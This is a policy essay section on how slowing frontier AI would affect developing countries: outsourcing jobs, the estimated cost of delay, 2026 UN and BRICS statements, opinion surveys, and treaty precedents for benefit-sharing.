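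So far, AI has both helped and threatened these workers. The World Bank reports that customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15 percent more productive, on average, with an AI assistant. If all 1.3 million outsourcing workers made the same gain, their employers could do the same work with about 170,000 fewer people. But if the lower cost brought in 15 percent more work, employers would still need all of them.

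According to the World Bank, generative AI has already reduced monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. In India, which has by far the region's largest outsourcing industry, entry-level workers have suffered most. The effect across all occupations is much smaller. After the release of ChatGPT, South Asian firms more exposed to AI reduced their listings by about 1.6 percent relative to less exposed firms, and the drop was larger at firms with foreign owners or customers.

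A comparison of 84 economies found a clear fall in listings for jobs AI could replace in rich countries, but a much smaller and statistically uncertain one elsewhere. Fewer listings don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, and technology companies in many countries were cutting back after 2022 for other reasons, so AI may not explain the whole fall. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. Other researchers have found that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect on it.

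Falling AI prices could produce this mixed picture and then quickly change it. Suppose an American call-centre agent costs $25 an hour and a Philippine agent $8. An AI system that does the same work for $10 an hour would replace the American but not the Filipino. At $5 it would replace both, and the American company would have no reason to send the work abroad. Low wages can protect a country for several years and then suddenly stop, so reassuring figures from 2025 are weak evidence about 2030.

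### How restraint might protect a development path

If the pessimists are right that AI will replace outsourced office work, AI restraint could protect an industry that poorer countries already have. The usual complaint is instead that restraint would keep these countries from producing frontier AI. A young Filipino who would have found work in a call centre would have an interest in slower AI, even if the Philippines never trains a large model.

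These jobs also matter more than their number suggests. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided about 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to become regional exporters of services while struggling to find work for educated young people. The World Bank's count of jobs at risk weights all jobs equally, so it understates what these countries could lose.

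But a freeze on new models would protect these jobs only from what AI cannot yet do. Companies could keep installing today's models, and the cost of running them could fall below that of the $8 agent in the example. Delaying new models by a year or two would give workers and governments some time to prepare, but it would not save the industry. Withdrawing existing models would protect these jobs best, but it would also take AI away from everyone who already benefits from it. Limits on general AI would not necessarily stop the narrower machines that may one day replace garment workers.

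The protection would also be uneven. Most people in Niger or Malawi will never work in an export call centre, and they would gain almost nothing from protecting those jobs. Even within the Philippines, a slowdown that helped call-centre workers might delay better diagnosis or teaching for others. The case for restraint as protection is therefore strongest for countries that already export office work, or have a good chance of doing so soon, and weak for most low-income countries.

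### The cost of a two-year delay

None of these models directly estimates the cost of AI restraint, but their results allow a rough estimate. The IMF considers a 4 percent gain possible for sub-Saharan Africa. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.39 percent a year, compounded.

Without a delay, AI raises output by 0.39 percent in the first year, 0.79 percent in the second, and so on up to 3.9 percent in the tenth (ignoring compounding). With a two-year delay, the country gets nothing for two years and then only the first eight of these gains. Over the decade it misses the last two, about 3.5 and 3.9 percent, which add up to roughly 7.5 percent of one year's output.

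Restraint would delay only the benefits that need models not yet built, because people could keep adopting existing ones. The 7.5 percent applies only if every benefit is delayed, so it has to be multiplied by the share of the gain that depends on new models. The table does this for three possible gains: the IMF's estimate for Africa under current conditions, its upper estimate, and the roughly 8 percent that the World Bank's most optimistic case would imply if it lasted for ten years.

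| Share of the gain that needs new models | Ten-year gain of 0.2% | Ten-year gain of 4% | Ten-year gain of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% of one year's output | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 14.6% |

In a country with an income of $2,000 per person, the losses in the middle column come to about $15, $75 or $149 per person over the decade. These are real losses for people that poor, but even the largest is less than a month's income.

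Nobody knows what share of the gain depends on future AI. The economic models measure exposure by what AI could do when economists built their indexes, mostly between 2021 and 2024, so existing AI should be able to deliver much of the 4 percent gain. That suggests the share is well below 100 percent. But for the same reason, the economic models leave out most of what future AI might add. If better AI would double the gain from 4 to 8 percent, the extra 4 points would depend entirely on it, and delaying just those points by two years would cost the full 7.5 percent.

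The length of the restraint matters at least as much. If the gain stopped growing at 4 percent, a country delayed by two years would lose just under 8 percent of a year's output before catching up in the twelfth year. A freeze lasting the whole decade would cost up to 21.6 percent of a year's output, or 10.8 percent if half of the gain needed new models, and the loss would grow for as long as the freeze continued.

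The loss also depends on who has to wait. In a World Bank model, Poland, a rich country, loses output it can't recover later if it delays adoption. But Poland would fall behind competitors that went ahead, whereas a general slowdown would hold them back too. A poorer country that spent those two years extending its electricity grid could lose less than the table suggests.

The same arithmetic applies to the harm that a delay would postpone. A country might earn 8 percent of its income from outsourced office work. If future AI gradually destroyed a quarter of that business over ten years and the workers found no other work, output would end up 2 percent lower, and a two-year delay would save about 3.8 percent of one year's output. If the country also stood to gain 4 percent from AI, half of it from new models, the delay would cost 3.7 percent, almost as much as it saved. In practice many of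 the workers would find other jobs, so for most countries the cost of delay would probably still exceed the saving.

### If AI could do nearly all work

These calculations all assume that AI changes the economy fairly gradually and leaves plenty for people to do. The World Bank notes one reason gains might stay modest even if AI becomes very good at some tasks. As those tasks get cheaper, people spend more of their money on things AI can't do, where productivity grows slowly. If AI could do nearly everything, this limit on gains would largely disappear.

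The multiplication that most of these estimates rely on would also fail if AI did every task and saved all the labour. The formula would give a gain of 57 percent, which is labour's share of costs. But once machines can do a worker's job, companies can build more machines, so the number of workers no longer limits output. Growth then depends on how fast people can build chips, power stations and robots, and the formula includes none of these.

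Wages are an even bigger problem for the models. In most of the economy that Cerutti and colleagues simulate, firms combine labour and capital according to a standard equation:

output = A × capitalᵃ × labour¹⁻ᵃ

Here A is productivity and a is capital's share of income. In a competitive market, workers always receive the remaining share, 1 − a, so anything that raises A also raises wages. The equation therefore rules out, by assumption, the possibility that machines make workers unnecessary. If a machine could do any job for a dollar an hour, employers in any country would have little reason to pay a person more than that, and a country whose main asset was its workers would have much less to sell.

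Measures of exposure and preparedness would also stop being useful. Farm and factory workers now count as barely exposed, but in the World Bank's most advanced scenario, AI spreads to manual tasks and more than half of jobs in poorer countries are exposed by 2035. Preparedness would matter less if AI could supply the skills a country lacks.

A delay would then matter far more, and it could harm or help a country. If very capable AI made the world economy grow by 20 percent a year, a two-year delay would leave a country that shared fully in that growth about 31 percent poorer at any given date than it would otherwise have been. A country that lost its export industries and owned none of the machines could gain from each year of delay, unless cheaper goods or transfers from abroad made up for its lost income.

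## Statements and surveys: what poorer countries say they would lose

Economic models measure lost output, but governments may mind other losses more. In speeches and declarations in 2026, poorer countries complained that they can't produce AI, that they can't get enough of it, and that others write the rules. Hardly any were responding to a specific proposal for AI restraint, so what they would say about one is partly guesswork.

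### The United Nations in September 2026

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the meeting that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News reports that she also objected to those countries being given standards they had too little part in writing.

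Her first complaint, about production, is a natural one for a country that exports tantalum and imports the electronics made with it. But only about one in five Congolese has electricity, and a cap on frontier training would not stop any project that Congo is close to starting. Her second complaint is more pressing, because the United States and China could agree on a cap within a few years and present it to everyone else.

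The United States objected most clearly to a pause. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to a Chinese-language news report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France's foreign minister came closest to the opposite view, saying that AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

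The Center on International Cooperation notes that Kratsios also warned against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance". A Congolese diplomat might welcome his rejection of a pause but still lose from his rejection of shared rules, because poorer countries have little influence over AI without such rules. The World Bank finds that developing countries are systematically underrepresented in AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

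The safety researchers and the poorer countries had similar worries about concentration of power. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council it was one of three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This is much the same worry as Wagner's, and restraint could make the threat better or worse depending on who keeps the existing models.

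In the General Assembly that month, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. The count measures only attention, since it would include both a president who praised a chatbot for farmers and one who feared runaway AI. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. Only the first question is about production. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, compared AI with climate change and concluded that developing countries should have an equal voice, which is different from having lighter duties.

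### Declarations from New Delhi and Shanghai

The New Delhi Declaration came out of a summit that India hosted in February 2026. In its preamble, the participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026) wrote that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity", which frames the issue as one of access. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its principles as voluntary. The United States and China both signed, and a text that they and dozens of poorer countries could all accept was unlikely to oblige anyone to hand over models or chips.

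In its editorial *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, complained that translation tools handle some widely spoken languages badly and that medical tools are less reliable for some ethnic groups. It feared that people in the Global South (roughly, the developing countries) would become dependent on products that do not serve them well. It welcomed a supercomputer project in India as a way for nations to develop AI instead of licensing it from abroad. The project's partners include G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, and the American chip company Cerebras, so India would still depend on foreign companies, but on a wider range of them. The Emirates are also a rich country with AI to sell, which may influence what their newspapers say on behalf of the Global South.

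BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, also wrote mainly about access and growth. In May its foreign ministers called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The declaration its leaders adopted in New Delhi on 12 September (BRICS, 2026) recognises AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to Zhang (2026), *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*.

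The Indian commentator Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, complains that BRICS leaders acknowledged AI's risks but offered no restraint on frontier development. The complaint is a little harsh, because Amodei published his call for a slowdown on the day they adopted their text. They could, however, have responded to the AI workers' July statement. Their silence is still difficult to interpret, because BRICS works by consensus and its members range from China, which builds frontier models, to Ethiopia, which doesn't. Any members that favoured a slowdown would have had to persuade China first.

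Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, spoke more directly about production at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities. He added that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with China and others. Chen reports that China was using the conference to court developing countries with an offer of training and infrastructure, so guests had some reason to sound enthusiastic. Enkhbayar also seems to have been thinking of rules that would burden young companies in emerging markets. A cap that applied only to frontier AI would not affect a start-up in Ulaanbaatar, but one with a low threshold could.

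### Southern civil society

The most detailed demands came from two networks of civil-society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. They issued a joint statement in July 2026, before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Lean (2026) describes the statement for the Third World Network in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*.

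The networks apply the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI, arguing that richer countries should support "locally-led AI infrastructures and models in the South" because an unequal world economy has kept poorer countries from developing their own. They also want a public computing facility that researchers from developing countries could use, with research centres linked through a central hub. They consider open models insufficient because developers often have to host and distribute them on a few companies' infrastructure. Their worry about dependence has some basis. Lean cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American language models received about 93 percent of visits to the main platforms in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 percent.

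None of this is a request for exemption from limits. The networks want AI innovation to follow the precautionary principle, and they call for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. These bans would restrict how AI is sold and used, whereas most proposals to slow AI restrict training. Much of what the networks would ban is narrow AI, which a cap on frontier AI would not affect.

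The table sets each demand against a cap on frontier training that leaves existing models running.

| Who | Main demand | Kind of loss | Would the cap stand in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo's foreign minister | A part in designing AI and writing its standards | Production, a say | Hardly, for design in the near future; for standards, it depends who drafts the cap |
| New Delhi Declaration | Shared benefits | Access | Only for benefits that need better models |
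| BRICS | Accessible AI resources, growth | Mostly access | Yes for China's frontier companies; for others, only where they need better models |
| Enkhbayar | Freedom to start before regulation | Production | Only if the threshold is low |
| The two Southern networks | Local models, public computing, a ban on some uses | All three | Probably not, if the threshold is high |

A frontier cap would block fewer of these demands than people imply when they invoke the Global South against it. Most of the demands are unmet now, even without a cap.

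### Whose loss a government describes

A government speaks for its ministries and companies as well as for its poor. An interior ministry that has just bought facial recognition would count the networks' moratorium as a loss, but the people it watches might welcome it. A ministry of industry hopes for data centres, while a call-centre worker in Manila has reason to want AI to improve more slowly. That worker's interest has so far hardly featured in official speeches about access and opportunity.

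Governments also give up nothing by making demands like these. Wagner did not have to choose between a national model and cheaper use of a foreign one, and a government that had to pay might choose differently. "AI restraint" could mean a two-year delay, a permanent ban or the withdrawal of tools already in use, and few governments of poorer countries have said publicly which of these they could accept. The statements are better evidence of how these governments would bargain than of what they would choose. A government that complains this often about being left out of rule-making will probably want to be included before it discusses thresholds.

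### Arguments about restraint itself

In his foreword to the World Bank's 2026 report, Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, advises poorer countries to leave fears of an AI doomsday to richer ones and to worry instead about being late for another technological revolution. He writes that Britain was about four times richer per person than India when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century.

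The Indian example supports him less than he suggests. India had railways and mechanised cotton mills by the 1850s, earlier than many countries that later overtook it, so lateness can't be the whole explanation. Gill himself warned in June that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries if the poor ones lacked the conditions to use it. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports the Bank's figure that the 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity.

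Gill's advice divides the labour sensibly, since a health ministry with three AI specialists should probably have them working on clinics. Most of what he recommends, such as small models that run offline, off-the-shelf tools and predictive AI in government offices, would remain possible under a freeze. His programme is therefore a strong reason to adopt AI quickly but gives little reason to oppose a frontier cap. But if poorer countries leave AI's dangers to rich countries, rich countries will also write the rules about them, which is what Wagner complained of.

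Mithun MK starts from a similar point but reaches the opposite conclusion, calling for a temporary pause that outsiders can verify. It would include independent evaluators inside the frontier companies, agreed capability levels that would trigger more testing or a halt, and a fixed review date. Mithun MK argues that India should propose this to the United States and China and demand wider access, public-interest computing and local-language systems in return, because otherwise a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

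That is true of a cap below today's level. A freeze at today's level would let India catch up, but only if it lasted several years. The article's remedies are mostly about access, and the Indian commentator who wrote it does not ask for India to be exempt. This is telling because India is one of the few poorer countries with a plausible future at the frontier.

A group of researchers, several of them from the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa, have argued that poorer countries have reasons of their own to worry about advanced AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, give six:

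- It could erode the advantage of cheap labour, first in outsourced office work and later, with better robots, in factories.
- It could make armed conflict more destructive, in the regions that already have the most of it.
- It could help repressive governments last longer.
- It could expose people to manipulation on a new scale.
- It could push their cultures further into the background.
- It could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

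Someone who thinks the last of these is science fiction can still take the other five seriously. The paper's example of Myanmar shows that access can also do harm. The share of people there with internet access rose from less than 1 percent in 2011 to roughly 44 percent by 2020. This brought information and business, but also platforms that people used to spread hatred and worsen ethnic violence.

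These are forecasts, and slowing the frontier would address only some of them. A repressive government can do a great deal with today's models and with narrow AI, so a freeze would leave much of that danger in place. The argument about jobs is a stronger case for delay, because it concerns work that AI can't yet do. Abungu and colleagues want everyone who cares about these countries to try to influence how highly capable AI develops, but they don't go as far as recommending a pause.

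The lead author had already considered what would happen if poorer countries took Gill's view. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, predict that governments which come to see highly capable AI as crucial to development will support weaker international rules, and may relax their own to attract companies that want to train models. They point to two cases in which a shared story gave poorer countries unusual influence:

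- Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, India argued that developing countries needed room to grow. The final text has developed countries take the lead with economy-wide cuts and only encourages the others to move towards them.
- During the AIDS crisis, South Africa and others argued that public health mattered more than patents. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of patented drugs, and in 2003 they let countries that couldn't make such copies import them.

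The drug case is the closer parallel to AI for most poorer countries. Permission to manufacture drugs greatly helped countries with a drug industry but did very little for the rest until they could also import them.

The evidence from 2026 suggests the prediction was half right. The idea that AI is a lifeline has spread, but the New Delhi and BRICS declarations promote AI without opposing limits on it. Abungu and colleagues recommend bringing poorer countries into the talks early, because governments that have to fight for a voice will distrust the outcome. That advice looks better after the September speeches than it did in 2023.

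### What the public thinks

Opinion surveys generally find more enthusiasm for AI in Asian middle-income countries than in the West. In April and May 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults under 75 in 32 countries whether they agreed that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". Stanford's AI Index reported these results, among others:

| Country | Agreed |
|---|---|
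| China | 83% |
| Indonesia | 80% |
| Thailand | 77% |
| Canada | 40% |
| United States | 39% |
| Netherlands | 36% |

None of the 32 countries Ipsos polled is low-income. Ipsos mostly polls online, and it warns that its samples in countries such as Indonesia and China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The problem would be much worse in low-income countries, where about 23 percent of people are online. If 80 percent of internet users there liked AI, the share of the whole population who like it could be anywhere from 18 to 95 percent.

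An older survey reached people without internet access. For the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll of 2019, Gallup interviewed more than 150,000 people in 142 countries, in person or by phone. Gallup asked whether machines that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In East Asia, 59 percent expected them mostly to help. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 49 percent expected them mostly to harm, slightly more than in North America. People in countries poorer than the United States are evidently not always optimistic about AI. But the interviews took place three years before ChatGPT was released, and many people were judging something they had never used.

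Employers are also hopeful. The World Bank finds that firms expect AI to bring large productivity gains and have good effects on employment, though their employees might have answered differently about employment.

People can like AI and still want it to develop more slowly, but pollsters have asked about slowing it mostly in rich countries. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The same year, in a poll of 2,000 Americans for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

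The same wording would not work well in Malawi or Bangladesh, because it leaves out what people there might give up. A better survey would ask whether they would wait two more years for better medical and teaching tools in return for a lower risk of disaster, and separately whether they would give up tools they already have. It would also have to reach people who have never used a chatbot. They make up most of the population in the poorest countries, and at first they would lose the least from either waiting or giving up existing tools.

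## Moral and legal argument: what can be claimed if the loss is access

When a treaty stops a country from making something, one remedy is to delay the ban for that country. A country that imports its AI has more reason to ask for supply, money or a share of what others earn from AI. States have made such promises before and kept them unevenly.

### Exemption or compensation

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came to use both remedies. It gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to phase them out, and in 1990 the parties also set up a fund to pay these countries' extra costs. China and India, which could make the chemicals themselves, joined only after the parties had agreed on the fund. The extra years were valuable because Indian factories could keep making the chemicals during that time.

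For AI, the value of an exemption is roughly

value of exemption = chance of being able to build while the limit lasts × gain from building

Suppose Liberia has a one-in-a-thousand chance of building frontier AI and would gain $10 billion from it. Its exemption would be worth $10 million, or about $2 per Liberian. If India has a 30 percent chance over twenty years and would gain $100 billion, its exemption would be worth $30 billion. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones would show a similar gap.

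A country that can't build advanced AI could still rent out its exemption. Liberia has one of the world's largest shipping registries, although Liberians own very few of the ships. Similarly, an American company could put a data centre in an exempt country and train a model there that it may not train at home. The host would earn fees and some jobs, but the dangerous system would still exist. Negotiators could restrict the exemption to locally owned developers, but that would make it nearly worthless again to the host.

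Restraint can still reduce risk when some projects are exempt. If each of ten frontier projects had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 40 percent. A treaty that stopped eight of them would cut it to about 10 percent. But the projects might use the same methods and fail in the same way, and then stopping eight would help much less. Engineers and chips would also move to the two exempt projects.

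A later deadline has a similar defect. Deeper cuts elsewhere can offset ten more years of coal, but not ten more years of frontier training, which could produce the system the treaty is meant to prevent. Compensation avoids this problem because a country can receive money or access to permitted models without anyone training a more dangerous one.

### The right to benefit from science

The closest thing to a legal right of access is Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds more than 170 states. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Article 2(1) commits the parties to work towards the covenant's rights, partly through international assistance. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) concludes from these two articles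 that closing the AI divide is a duty of cooperation, not charity.

The duty is legally binding but vague. States must realise the right progressively, within their available resources, but the covenant doesn't specify how much a rich country owes or to whom, so a government could point to almost any aid programme as its contribution. The United States and China have nearly all the frontier computing power, but only China is a party to the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. A UN committee can criticise a party's record but cannot order it to supply anything.

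An opponent of restraint could also cite Article 15, which requires states to take steps to develop science and to respect the freedom needed for research. But Article 4 lets states limit the covenant's rights by law to promote the general welfare. A cap adopted for safety would probably qualify, especially if it had a review date. A rule that cut poorer countries off from existing models while richer ones kept using them would be much harder to defend.

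Moral arguments support a broader claim than the law does. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) give five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share those benefits.

Their argument from human rights is strongest where people lack health care, food or schooling, but it no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. They also doubt that most ordinary uses of AI are yet necessary for meeting those needs. Two of their other arguments still apply beyond that point. One is that technologists can do great good at relatively small cost, and the other is that it is unfair for life chances to depend so heavily on where people are born. Another argument is that AI developers draw on centuries of shared knowledge and on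 the present work of teachers, miners and taxpayers around the world, who should get something back. The last is that the rules of the world economy are unjust and that technology is a powerful way to correct the results.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others. They reject only an exclusive claim to the benefits, and they leave open how much each person should get. Their argument therefore supports some sharing of AI's gains whether or not anyone restrains AI, but it doesn't establish whether restraint would increase what is owed.

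### What earlier promises have delivered

Four international agreements contain promises that resemble a claim to access:

| Agreement | What poorer countries may expect | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Useful medical and farming projects, few power stations |
| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | A share of earnings from the international seabed | No commercial mining, so no earnings |
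| Nagoya Protocol (2010) | Payment for the use of their genetic resources | Some contracts, mostly for modest sums |
| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | A share of vaccines and other products in a pandemic | Not yet in force |

The Law of the Sea Convention makes the international seabed the common heritage of mankind and requires states to share the benefits with particular regard to developing countries. A company that wants to explore for metal-rich nodules must normally propose an area large enough for two mines. The International Seabed Authority then reserves half of it for developing countries or for its own mining company.

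The Authority still has no rules for commercial mining, having delayed them again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The United States never joined the convention and has begun to license mining under its own law. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution, because that duty is separable from the convention's terms on who gets the minerals. If so, a powerful state can escape the obligation to share the minerals more easily than the duty to prevent pollution.

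The common heritage rule doesn't extend to AI, because the seabed it covers lies outside every country's territory, while AI models belong to companies and are kept within a country's borders. The rule's practice of reserving half of each proposed mining area is more useful, since a treaty could similarly require any developer with permission for a large training run to set aside part of its computing time for poorer countries.

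Under the Nagoya Protocol, a company that wants to use a country's plants or microbes generally needs the country's consent and must agree on terms. In a related South African case, the rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay the San and Khoi peoples 1.5 percent of the price farmers receive. The first annual payment was about $700,000. Such payments help particular communities, but they are far too small to change a country's prospects. Companies can also work from genetic sequences in public databases without asking for a sample. Poorer countries have the same difficulty with AI training data, much of which developers have already copied from the internet.

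Advocates of AI restraint take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model more often than any other treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a version of it among four possible arrangements. The treaty's Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €100 million a year helping countries with uses such as radiotherapy and pest control. But supplier countries decide which equipment to sell, and they rarely share the technology for enriching uranium. In 2008 they lifted their ban on nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the treaty. Because of its size and strategic importance, India gained more than many members had under Article IV.

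### The pandemic agreement

Negotiators of the pandemic agreement have tried to make sharing enforceable. Countries would provide samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would supply vaccines, tests and drugs in return. A World Health Assembly committee approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

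The headline target is for manufacturers to provide the World Health Organization (WHO) with 20 percent of their production during a pandemic emergency. Third World Network points out that only half of this is a guaranteed donation. The rest is for sale at affordable prices, and each manufacturer's commitment depends on its nature and capacity.

States can't ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on how the exchange will work, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year to do so. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, attribute the delay largely to richer countries' reluctance to commit to binding contracts at the moment of access. Namibia's delegate warned that if sharing pathogens is a firm duty and sharing benefits is optional, "we will have written inequity into international law with our own hands".

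*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that by July the African and European proposals both included binding contracts. They still differed on where to keep the data and when the duty to share benefits should begin. In November the member states said they were aiming to finalize the annex in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

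An older WHO arrangement for influenza has got further. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected Indonesians could not afford vaccines made from them. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework under which large manufacturers have signed contracts to supply WHO with a share of their future pandemic flu vaccines. Those contracts exist largely because Indonesia had samples vaccine makers needed, though no flu pandemic has tested them yet.

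Most poorer countries have little to withhold from AI companies. They can withhold their signatures, which matter if a treaty needs wide support, and some have minerals or large numbers of users. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, suggests another source of leverage. Governments should impose the duty to share when they authorise and buy the finished product, because it is hard to prove which company used which pathogen sample. For AI, governments could impose the duty when they approve a training run. A developer would need that approval under a cap anyway, and officials could refuse it unless the company agreed to supply poorer countries. Nobody would have to prove whose data went into the model. But those officials would mostly be American or Chinese, so poorer countries would have to get the condition into the treaty before they signed.

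### Current proposals for sharing AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides benefit-sharing proposals into sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the proceeds.

*Shared computing.* The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests a global AI facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share equipment that few could afford alone. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres, funded partly by development banks, with an explicit mandate to serve developing countries. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a first hub, built around India's public supercomputers, that would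 offer computing credits and multilingual models.

A shared computing centre for adapting models would be quite cheap. A thousand chips with their servers, at $31,000 per chip, cost $31 million. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in a year. That is enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens some 300,000 times, or to train about a dozen models with 10²⁴ operations each. A single run of 10²⁶ operations would take eight years, so a centre of this size could restore much of the work of adapting models but none of the work at the frontier.

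Suppliers could guarantee access to permitted models by committing to serve every member country, at lower prices in poorer ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes differentiated licences of this kind, along with patent pools like those that widened access to some medicines. Patent pools would probably help less with AI, where the main obstacles are secret methods, private weights and a shortage of chips. Suppliers seem able to afford low prices. At the four cents per patient that the Kenyan clinics paid, a billion clinic visits would cost $40 million in model fees.

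Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that such efforts may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly anyway. That may already be true for a student in São Paulo with a phone. It is much less true for people without electricity or an internet connection, who would need more than a guaranteed licence.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. Under the earlier middle estimate, a two-year delay would cost a billion people with an average income of $2,000 $75 each, or $75 billion in total. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 4 percent of what rich governments give in aid. Those governments could afford it, but aid budgets are easy to cut, and an AI fund might take money from other aid.

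Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives this as an example of deliberate sharing. Suppose a company pledges 1 percent of yearly profit between $120 billion (about 0.1 percent of world output) and $1.2 trillion, and 20 percent of any profit above that. With a profit of $200 billion, it would owe $800 million, or 12 cents for each person in the poorer countries. With a profit of $2.4 trillion, it would owe about $251 billion, or $37 each.

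A windfall clause shares exceptional AI profits, which restraint makes less likely. It would therefore pay least while a treaty limits AI, which makes it poor compensation for the treaty. It better addresses fears about what happens without restraint, or after the limit ends.

*Position* (2026), a paper on "token taxes", favours taxing AI where people use it, so that countries without their own computing power also get revenue. Such a tax would still raise revenue during a freeze, because people would keep using existing models. It would also raise the price of AI for the users a poorer country most wants to reach, unless the government exempted schools and clinics.

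| Proposal | Loss it would repair | Under a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing | Production, mainly the work of adapting models | Works, if the treaty permits the centre |
| Guaranteed access | Access to existing tools | Works, but supplies nothing above the limit |
| Funds | Income lost through slower progress | Work for as long as donors pay |
| Windfall commitments | A share of very large future gains | Probably pay little |
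| Taxes on use | Revenue from profits that foreign companies earn locally | Work, but may raise prices |

None of these would give a clinic the better diagnostic model that a treaty had prevented. Money could pay for substitutes, such as more nurses or wider use of the present model. That might be a good exchange for most low-income countries, since so many people there don't yet use existing AI.

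### Claims to a technology that does not exist

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. It is easy to see what the Chamberlens owed to others, because the forceps already existed. Under a freeze, the next AI model does not exist, and a sceptic may object that nobody can have a right to something that no one has made.

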